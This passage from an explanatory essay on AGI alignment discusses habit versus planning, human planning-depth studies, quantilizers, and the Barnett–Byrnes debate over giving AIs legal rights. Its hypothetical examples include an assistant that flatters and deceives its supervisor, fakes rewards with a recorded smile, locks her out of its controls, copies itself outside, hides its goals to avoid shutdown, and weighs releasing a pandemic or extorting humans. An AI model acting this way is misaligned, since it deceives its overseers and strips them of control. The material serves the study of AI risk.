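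Ordinary people often seem to leave harmful actions out of the options they consider, and Lockwood and colleagues cite research suggesting that they do. Most shoppers, for example, don't have to decide against stealing, because the idea doesn't occur to them. The machine in Byrnes's forecast is modeled on the brain, so a critic can reasonably ask why it would copy the brain's planning but not its habits.

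A brain-like agent probably wouldn't recalculate the benefits of honesty before every sentence, and good routines could make it safe to work with for a long time. However, the same reward that trains the critic also trains the routines. An assistant that gets more smiles for flattery than for honest work will develop a habit of flattery. Even in mice, the repetition signal only preserved behavior that reward had first selected.

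Habits can also serve harmful ends. A practiced swindler doesn't need to think about how to win someone's trust. If the assistant selects a goal out of habit, such as keeping its supervisor smiling, it can plan toward that goal without checking whether it still benefits her.

Stored aversions also offer little protection against some kinds of harm. They attach mainly to actions, so they give an agent little reason to prevent harm it could simply allow. Cushman cites brain scans suggesting that people condemn harmful actions more or less automatically, but need deliberate thought to fully condemn harmful failures to act. Aversions also depend on past experience, and the assistant has never copied itself to an outside server or locked anyone out of its controls, so it has no stored value for either. Under Daw, Niv and Dayan's rule, planning should control behavior in unfamiliar situations.

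An abstract aversion might fill this gap. If the assistant has learned to avoid the goal "deceive a person," rather than particular false sentences, the aversion could apply to a trick it has never tried. This would require the assistant to recognize the trick as deception, and its training to have taught it to avoid deceiving people rather than just to avoid getting caught.

A planner can also overrule a habit when following it would sacrifice too much. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* proposes that the brain controls its habits when it expects doing so to be worthwhile. If that is right, a large prize for lying would weaken honesty both by raising the planned value of the lie and by giving planning more weight. The people who ignored the signal for a disconnected electrode easily overrode 33 trials of practice.

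Old habits can be much harder to break than new ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes research in which people made plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y." The plans disrupted a habit acquired over five days in a laboratory, but they didn't stop people from smoking. So the argument from habit would be stronger for an agent whose good habits were as hard to break as an addiction. But unlike a smoker, who can't edit the brain circuits involved, an AI that understood its own code might be able to delete a habit that got in its way.

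It might not need to edit anything, because ordinary learning can wear down the aversion, as it wore down the assistant's dislike of deception. The person who gives planning half the weight lies 27 percent of the time. If a lie succeeds and brings a reward of 0.6, the update rule with α at 0.2 raises the stored value from −1 to −0.68, and the chance of telling the next such lie rises to 45 percent. After a second success, the stored value is −0.42 and the chance is 61 percent. After five successes, the stored value is positive and both systems favor lying.

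Refusing ever to lie would keep successful lies from weakening an agent's aversion to lying. But Crockett points out that planning can train stored values through imagined experience. An agent that repeatedly imagined successful lies could lose its aversion without telling one. Imagination can also strengthen the aversion if the agent dwells on getting caught or on the other person's distress, but imagining the distress helps only if the agent minds it.

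Suppose instead that each lie carries an innate penalty of 1.6, whether or not anyone finds out. A successful lie then brings a total reward of −1, and the stored value stays at −1 however often the agent lies. A planner that foresees the penalty also rates the lie at −1, so the reward function keeps the agent honest whatever weight the agent gives to habit.

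## Limits on how far people and machines plan ahead

Even when people plan instead of acting from habit, they usually consider only a few steps and a few options. A scheme to take power seems to need more. To lock out its supervisor, the office assistant would have to learn how the controls work, get access to them, hide what it was doing and prepare for her response, all before it got any extra smiles. If brain-like AGI planned the way people do, it might never find such a scheme, or might drop it at the first unpleasant step. It might also settle for a plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*.

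No planner can consider everything. A chess player has about thirty possible moves per turn, which allows about 24 million sequences of five moves and about 656 billion of eight. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further in the same time. Every planner therefore needs shortcuts, and how safe those shortcuts make the planner depends on what they leave out.

### How people cut their plans short

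One shortcut is *pruning*, which means ignoring everything beyond some point in a possible plan. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people prune when they reach a large loss. Its 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and each exit brought a gain or a loss. Participants had to plan two to eight moves, choosing among as many as 256 sequences.

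The largest gain was 140, and people could often reach it only by first taking a large loss, which was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the first group, some equally good route always avoided the loss, so people gave up nothing by pruning, or ignoring what lay beyond the loss. In the other two groups, pruning cost them money, but they did it about as much. An estimated 40 of the 46 people were more likely to break off a line of thought after a large loss than elsewhere. People also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this didn't explain the pruning.

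Suppose a route starts with a loss of 70 and then brings a gain of 140, so it is worth 70 overall. Someone who stops planning at the loss half the time counts only half of the gain on average, so the route seems worth nothing. With three moves to plan, people facing a loss of 70 often accepted it to get the gain that followed, but they tended to miss the same route when it lay deeper in a five-move problem.

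A planner that pruned like this would miss schemes that begin with a loss. For example, an assistant that had to give up a week of smiles to study the controls might never consider what it could do afterwards. But many routes to power begin with something pleasant, such as a promotion or a bigger budget. And deceiving someone counts as a loss only for an agent that minds deceiving people.

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated how far ahead people look in a version of tic-tac-toe where the first player to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board wins. They fitted a computer model of search to each player's moves. The model matched the players best when it looked four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves.

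Over five sessions of practice, 30 people gained about one move of planning depth and 90 points on the Elo scale, enough to beat their former selves in about 63 percent of games. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. In another experiment, people who had 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than those who had five, but they didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

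The true depths may be lower, because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and it gives lower estimates when it has a rule for stopping early. Its plans are also definite only for the first few moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes people's thinking about games they don't know yet as "fast and flat", but it models experts as searching about five moves deep.

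### Planning further when it pays

People don't plan to the same depth in every situation. In another set of experiments, players guided a cartoon spider through a web of hidden gains and losses. They could reveal the gain or loss at a point by clicking on it and waiting three seconds, so their clicks showed which parts of a plan they were considering. In the basic version, 95 players spent 82 percent of their clicks on a route that looked at least as good as any other. They earned about one point less per round than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks.

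In a second version, the large gains and losses were all at the far ends of the paths. Players tended to follow one path toward its end, past small losses, before looking at another. When people could reveal points in any order, they most often looked at the far end first.

The screen kept track of what the players had already found, and they might have planned less well if they had needed to remember it themselves. Still, the results suggest people look further ahead when the distant future matters more. An agent that could gain a great deal from control might also look further ahead.

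Satisficing can also be a sensible response to the cost of thinking. Suppose an agent examines plans one at a time. Their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and examining each one costs *c*. If the best plan so far is worth *x*, one more look will improve on it by (1 − *x*)²/2 on average. The agent should stop once this is no more than *c*, so a plan is good enough when its value is at least

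$$x = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

If examining each plan deducts 0.02 from the agent's score, the standard is 0.80 and the agent examines five plans on average. If the deduction is a hundred times smaller, the standard rises to 0.98 and the agent examines fifty plans on average. The office assistant's honest work has an expected score of 0.80, which just meets the first standard. Only the recorded smile, which scores 0.99 if nobody checks for tampering, meets the second.

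Designers could fix the standard at 0.80 regardless of how much effort thinking takes. The assistant would then have no reason to look for anything better than honest work, but it would still accept the recording if it thought of that plan first.

### Learning to seek power one step at a time

An agent can learn to seek power without planning far ahead. In this version of the room example, the agent chooses every day between a door to a single room and a door to a hub with three more rooms beyond it. Each room's value changes daily, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent sees only one step ahead, so it knows the single room's value that day but not the values of the rooms beyond the hub. The hub itself gives no reward. If the agent assigns the hub no value, it will take the single room every day.

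Suppose the agent now enters the hub once by accident. It can then see all three rooms, and the best of them is worth 0.75 on average. If its critic corrects a third of its error after each visit, the hub's stored value rises on average to 0.25 after one visit, 0.42 after two and 0.53 after three. At 0.25, the agent already chooses the hub on the one day in four when the single room is worth less than that, and these visits raise the stored value further.

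| Agent | How often it enters the hub | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one step ahead and gives the hub no value | Never | 0.50 |
| Sees one step ahead and has learned the hub's average value | Three days in four | 0.78 |
| Sees all four rooms from the start | Three days in four | 0.80 |

The short-sighted agent ends up entering the hub as often as the agent that sees everything, and does almost as well. People seem to learn the value of money and status in much the same way. Someone who has often found money useful will want more of it even with nothing particular in mind to buy.

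Shallow search can therefore delay power-seeking without preventing it. The delay could be long, since an agent that never enters the hub never learns its value. The agent also stores values only for hubs it has visited. The office assistant has never controlled a company, so it would have to generalize from smaller gains, such as access to another set of files. An agent that learned this way would probably seek power in small steps similar to ones that had worked before, which would give people more chances to notice than a single well-planned coup would.

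### Search and stored answers

Beren Millidge, who thinks that empathy arises naturally in brains that learn to predict rewards, describes two ways to find good actions in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022). In *direct optimization*, an agent works out the best response to each new situation on the spot, for example by searching through possible moves. In *amortized optimization*, it has learned from many solved cases to go straight from a situation to an answer. The learning takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many later answers that each take little. The one-step agent relies mainly on an amortized value for the hub.

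Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to carry different risks. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things that look nothing like its past behavior, so its safety depends on its reward function. An amortized agent will probably stay closer to what it has learned, and developers can influence it through its training examples. In Millidge's view, Yudkowsky pictures AGI as a direct optimizer of unlimited power, while shard theory describes amortized agents.

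Most practical planners combine searching for a plan with amortization, which means giving quick answers learned in training. Millidge thinks, with a lot of uncertainty, that the first AGI will probably be a mostly amortized hybrid, because planning in an open-ended world takes so much computation. Humans also combine habit and planning. A network trained to give quick answers might still learn to search internally, and developers might then think it safer than it is. Millidge considers internal search difficult for current networks, which process each input in a fixed number of steps.

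Researchers can measure what search adds to a game-playing program by switching it off. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, did this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and its search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared chess programs with and without search. In the table, the chess programs without search rely on a network that estimates who will win. The Go and chess ratings use different scales.

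| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By the usual Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search, would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo (rated 3,144) that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

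Ruoss and colleagues also trained a chess network that never searches. They had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, and they trained the network to predict those scores. It plays the move with the highest predicted score. In fast online games against people, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. It also solved 95.4 percent of a large set of puzzles, almost exactly as many as AlphaZero did with search, although each puzzle required a sequence of correct moves.

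An agent can carry out a strategy several steps long without looking several steps ahead if its stored values are good enough. However, the Go and chess networks got much of their knowledge from search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves its own search selected, and the chess network learned from Stockfish, an engine that uses search. A developer could likewise use search to train an agent's habits, even if the final product doesn't search.

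The chess network also had trouble finishing games from overwhelmingly strong positions. It rated many moves as near-certain wins and chose among them almost at random, so it could start on one way to checkmate, switch to another, and occasionally draw or even lose. An agent like this might get into a powerful position and then fail to use it. But the weakness was easy to remedy. When the network rated its five best moves as at least 99 percent certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to check this and choose among them.

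Search can be powerful without being exhaustive. AlphaGo Zero examined 1,600 possible continuations before each move in its training games, while the first two stones alone can be placed in about 130,000 ways. It ignores nearly all possible continuations and still plays Go far better than any human.

### Limiting the search on purpose

Designers could also limit how hard an agent searches. AI safety researchers have proposed a kind of agent called a *quantilizer*, which doesn't simply take the action with the highest score. It starts from the actions that, say, a human assistant might take, and from how likely each one is. It then ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely the human would be to take each one. If the human would take action *a* with probability P(a), the quantilizer's probability is at most

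$$P_q(a) \le \frac{P(a)}{q}$$

Suppose a human assistant would show the camera a recorded smile on one working day in 100,000. A quantilizer that chose a plan for each day with *q* at 1 percent would do so on at most one day in 1,000, however well the trick scored. An agent that always took the best-scoring plan would do it every day if the trick scored best. The quantilizer's limit holds even if the designers didn't foresee the trick and their score doesn't rule it out.

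However, each of the quantilizer's plans is only about as good as the best of a hundred human plans. Lowering *q* improves the plans but weakens the protection, and if *q* is one in 100,000, the recorded smile may be the only plan left. The protection also weakens if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. With *q* at 1 percent, a three-step scheme could become a million times more likely than if the human were choosing. The designers also need an accurate model of what the human would do, and the probability of rare harmful acts is among the hardest things to estimate.

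A quantilizer combines imitation and search, which Byrnes treats as the two main ways to find actions that work. MONA instead stops later rewards from counting but leaves the agent free to search for the best next step.

Byrnes doubts that developers would keep limits like these. If they penalized unfamiliar plans, for example, he expects they would be disappointed with the results and lower the penalty until the original problem returned. They could do the same with *q*. This is a prediction about commercial pressure, and it would be less convincing if customers mostly wanted the kind of reliable work that good human employees already do.

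### Would limited planners become decent?

A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that ruthlessly pursuing outcomes may work best for a mind with unlimited data and computing power, but that evolution built people, who have limited minds and something like morality. The commenter concluded that morality must have worked better for minds with limits, so similar limits might make a machine moral too, as well as making schemes harder for it to find.

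Byrnes replies that evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social reward, and that a machine can't discover such a reward function by learning, because the reward function is part of the system that does the learning. He also points out that some sociopaths are intelligent and competent. Their brains presumably have much the same limits as other people's, so those limits alone can't explain why most people are kind.

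His point that a ruthless agent can make mistakes applies to shallow planning too. An assistant that plans only two steps ahead may never think of taking over the company, but it will still flatter its supervisor or blame a colleague if doing so benefits it within those two steps. It would at least do less damage than a better planner.

Byrnes worries most about AIs that could run a company for years, but doing that doesn't seem to require planning better than people do. People who plan only a few moves ahead in a board game have founded companies, and some have seized control of countries.

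They can do this partly because one step in a plan can stand for a lot of work. Someone may plan to get into medical school, qualify and then find a job in a hospital, which is only three steps but takes many years. A project with 12 small steps and 10 options at each has a trillion possible sequences. If the planner divides it into three stages and considers 10 possible aims for each, there are 1,000 combinations of aims. After choosing one, it considers 10,000 ways to carry out the four steps of each stage, which brings the total to about 31,000 possibilities. It can also leave the details of later stages until it reaches them.

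People seem to plan in this layered way. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* finds evidence for it in where people look on a map before they start moving. So planning five moves ahead in a board game reveals little about how many years ahead someone can plan. A scheme to take power can also have few steps, such as winning the supervisor's trust, getting her password and locking her out. But a plan this rough leaves out many ways it could fail, so an agent that relied on such plans might well make clumsy attempts that people could catch.

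### Which limits a machine would share

Some of these limits are specific to brains. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that the brain uses far less energy than modern AI systems, and that researchers believe expert players search far fewer positions than game programs do. In the four-in-a-row experiments, the model fit people's play best when it missed roughly a fifth of the relevant patterns on the board. A machine could plan by the same principles as the brain, but with more memory, faster hardware and fewer lapses of attention.

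Designers could also weaken or leave out the reflex to stop thinking ahead at a large loss. They might want to keep it for safety, but it cost Huys and colleagues' participants money and would sometimes cost an AI's owners money too. Byrnes's prediction about developers therefore seems most plausible for limits of this kind, which developers could remove cheaply and profitably.

Other limits apply to any computer. The number of possible plans grows so fast with their length that even an enormously faster computer could extend an exhaustive search by only a few steps. The world is also hard to predict. If each step of a plan goes as expected nine times in ten, a ten-step plan works exactly as written only 35 percent of the time, so it is often better to take a step, see what happens and plan again. These limits are a good reason to doubt that even a superintelligent AI would work out a flawless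 plot years in advance.

But an agent that can't foresee what it will need also has more reason to want things useful in many situations, such as money, computing power and allies. The one-step agent at the two doors learned to prefer the hub, though it never knew when it set out which room it would want.

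## Whether laws and markets would restrain indifferent agents

An agent that wants money or allies usually has to get them from others, either by fraud or by giving something in return. Most people give something in return, partly out of kindness and partly because fraud can backfire. A shopkeeper who cheats her customers loses them and may end up in court. If similar consequences restrained AIs, one that cared nothing about people could still be safe to live with.

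Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, defends a version of this view in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He proposes letting AI agents own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. He and Byrnes argued about it at length in the comments.

### An AI with something to lose

Barnett expects AI agents that can plan and act on their own within about a decade. He thinks some will have goals nobody intended, but the first of these will be too weak to take over the world. An owner could alter such an agent or switch it off at any time, so it would have good reason to hide its goals or try to escape. If it had legal rights, it could pursue its goals openly.

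Barnett's example is an AI that wants only paperclips and is about as capable as a human. If it steals, people may shut it down, and then it gets no more paperclips. If it can earn money, it can buy them. Barnett accepts that these incentives wouldn't restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks few goals are like that. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining breaks down, not just because they want different things. Barnett would also keep some controls on AIs.

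*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an earlier version of which Barnett drew on, models the argument as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won.

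But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking at the start.

### When betrayal pays

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. It can matter more than that. If *b* is the gain from each round of trade, γ is how much the next round counts compared with this one, and *G* is the gain from betrayal after allowing for the risk of failure or punishment, cooperation pays only while

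$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} > G$$

The left side is the value of the whole future relationship. If *b* is 3 and *G* is 5,000, trading is better than attacking only when γ is above 0.9994. An agent that discounts by 0.1 percent a round values endless trade at only 3,000, so it does better by attacking, no matter how many rounds are possible.

An agent that discounts by 0.01 percent values the same trade at 30,000 and doesn't attack. If machines take over most of the work it used to buy from people, so that each round is worth only 0.3, the trade is worth 3,000 and the agent attacks. It is as indifferent to people as before, but it needs them less. It would also attack if it became strong enough to push *G* above 30,000.

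Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could need people for a long time. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its servers, so that it could use its chips for something it valued more. The argument holds only if the AI is short of something people don't use up, such as AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people need to live, might seize the power supply and let them starve.

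Even when the argument works, it shows only that the AI would gain something from trading with people. For the AI to prefer trade, that gain must exceed what it could get by taking their property. Salib and Goldstein concede that this would not be true of an AI that could win a war with almost no losses or risk, though they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful. For instance, it would have to win before people could destroy what it wanted.

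Fearon's point about bargaining is less comforting when one side is much stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer to split everything peacefully. If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 94 percent from fighting and people about 5 percent. Both would still prefer a deal, but people could get no more than about 6 percent from it.

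Byrnes calls deals like this extortion. As people became weaker, he says, the offer would get worse, until AIs were offering them a painless death if they didn't resist. Barnett agrees that extortion could happen, but expects AIs to create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. A small share of the wealth of a far richer world could pay for a comfortable retirement, but only if the AIs kept paying it after people could no longer force them to.

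### Who enforces the rules

Byrnes, commenting on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, compared the proposal to stopping burglary by giving the burglars the money. He argued that wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for a way to get it. The paperclip AI can make more paperclips if it owns property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly releases a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. Suppose a pandemic would double its wealth, but there is a 40 percent chance that people will find out and take everything it has. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its current wealth, so it would release the pandemic.

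Barnett replied that a pandemic would damage an economy the AI still depended on, and that the survivors would retaliate. He argued that by the time people could no longer retaliate, they would be too unimportant to be worth attacking, just as hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's goals today. However, settlers have often driven hunter-gatherers off their land because they wanted it, not because they felt threatened. Barnett discussed a similar problem, that people harm wild animals by clearing forests. He thinks people would do better than animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up.

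Byrnes's main reply, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, is that institutions hold together because nearly everyone takes pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish people who don't. Suppose covering up a crime takes a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge. If 1 percent of each group would take a bribe, the chance that a randomly chosen officer, prosecutor and judge all would is one in a million. If everybody would take one at the right price, a rich enough criminal could bribe all three. Hiring inspectors to watch the judges doesn't solve the problem if the inspectors would take bribes too.

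He adds that a good constitution doesn't turn a deeply corrupt country into Switzerland. Designers of cryptocurrency organizations do try to assume that anyone might be a thief, but in his view those organizations have achieved little outside their own computer networks. He thinks people have no hope of inventing rules that would hold among agents that don't follow norms for their own sake.

Barnett attributes more to culture. He argues that people adopted contract law and banks because they worked, and only later came to feel that breaking a contract was wrong. He expects rational AIs with similar problems to develop similar motives. He also thinks most people avoid fraud mainly because they would seldom gain from it, and gives the example of students who started using ChatGPT to cheat once it worked. Byrnes answers that he has never weighed whether theft would benefit him, and that someone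 who spent months studying how to get away with it would probably find opportunities.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

It is usually hard to tell how much good behavior comes from norms and how much from enforcement, because countries with strong norms tend to have good police too. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found a case where the two effects could be separated. Diplomats at the United Nations could ignore New York's parking tickets because they had immunity, and between November 1997 and the end of 2002 they left more than 150,000 unpaid, worth over $18 million in fines. In late 2002, the city began taking away the diplomatic license plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets.

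| Diplomats from | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway, Sweden and Canada | 0 | 0 |

The average fell from 0.90 unpaid tickets a month to 0.02, or by about 98 percent. The total including paid tickets also fell by more than 90 percent, so diplomats hadn't just started paying. Norms also made a large difference. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country as uncorrupt as Norway would get about 80 percent fewer tickets than those from one as corrupt as Nigeria. They conclude that enforcement mattered more than these differences between countries.

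Barnett can take encouragement from this, since a credible penalty got nearly everyone to obey, whatever norms they had brought from home. The figures also make it hard to believe that 99 percent of people follow every norm for its own sake. But a purely selfish diplomat would have parked illegally whenever it was convenient, and the Norwegians had no unpaid tickets at all in five years. (Fear of embarrassment at home might explain some of this, though Fisman and Miguel found little sign of it.)

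Diplomats also left tickets unpaid more often the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was proportionally largest among those from the least corrupt countries. Norms may therefore weaken when people see that nobody enforces them.

The case can't show whether enforcement works against someone stronger than the enforcer. The city could take the plates whenever it liked, and no diplomat had the power to take over the city. Enforcement also relied on officials who kept writing tickets for years with little hope of collecting the money. Byrnes would ask who would do that job if all the officials were indifferent too.

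Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade itself makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis randomly assigned to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These people had ordinary social drives, though, so trade may have worked partly by making them like or trust one another.

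### Would cooperative AIs outcompete the rest?

Groups of agents that sincerely help each other might do better than groups whose members betray each other whenever it pays. Some people think humans became kind this way, and that competition could make AIs kind too.

Byrnes replies that competition can't favor kind AIs until somebody builds one. Evolution could try different innate drives over an enormous number of lifetimes, but AI developers can do only a few large training runs, so at most they let a search adjust a few numbers in the reward function. If nobody knows what kind of reward function produces kindness, he expects every AI that search could produce to be ruthless.

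He also doubts that AIs would need kindness to work together. They could sign elaborate contracts and perhaps check each other's intentions by reading each other's minds. One AI could run as thousands of copies that share what they learn. Two rivals could even merge by pooling their computers and designing a successor that served both their goals. AIs that cooperated this way would get the benefits of trust without caring about people.

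If AIs could prove their intentions to each other, they might also be able to prove them to people, which would make promises between AIs and people easier to believe. But people would need tools for checking an AI's intentions that the AI couldn't fool. And an honest AI that planned to cooperate only as long as it benefited would have to reveal that plan.

### How much power each side has

Byrnes agrees with Barnett that indifferent AIs will find it profitable to cooperate with people and that companies will make a lot of money from them, but he doesn't expect this to last. He thinks AIs will become so numerous and capable that they could kill everyone and run the world by themselves, and that they will do so if none of them cares about people.

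The dispute depends mainly on whether any group of AIs that can act together will ever be able to defeat people easily, and whether it would still need anything from them afterward. If no group ever can, law and trade could restrain even completely indifferent agents. If a group can, and would no longer need people, good laws won't help unless someone stronger than that group is willing to enforce them.

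If there were many AIs of similar strength, each would want courts to protect its property from the others, and the same courts might protect people. Barnett also suggests that today's AIs would want a rule against harming weaker agents, because newer AIs will one day overtake them. But AIs could agree on rules that protect only themselves. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when loans came due, and his other subjects' property rights survived the expulsion.

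Salib and Goldstein would try to stop the balance of power from shifting too far. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret. They also suggest that courts should uphold an AI's contracts only while it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous. These limits would make Barnett's proposal considerably safer. But an indifferent AI would break them too if it gained enough from it, so people would have to start enforcing the limits while humans were still more powerful than AIs.
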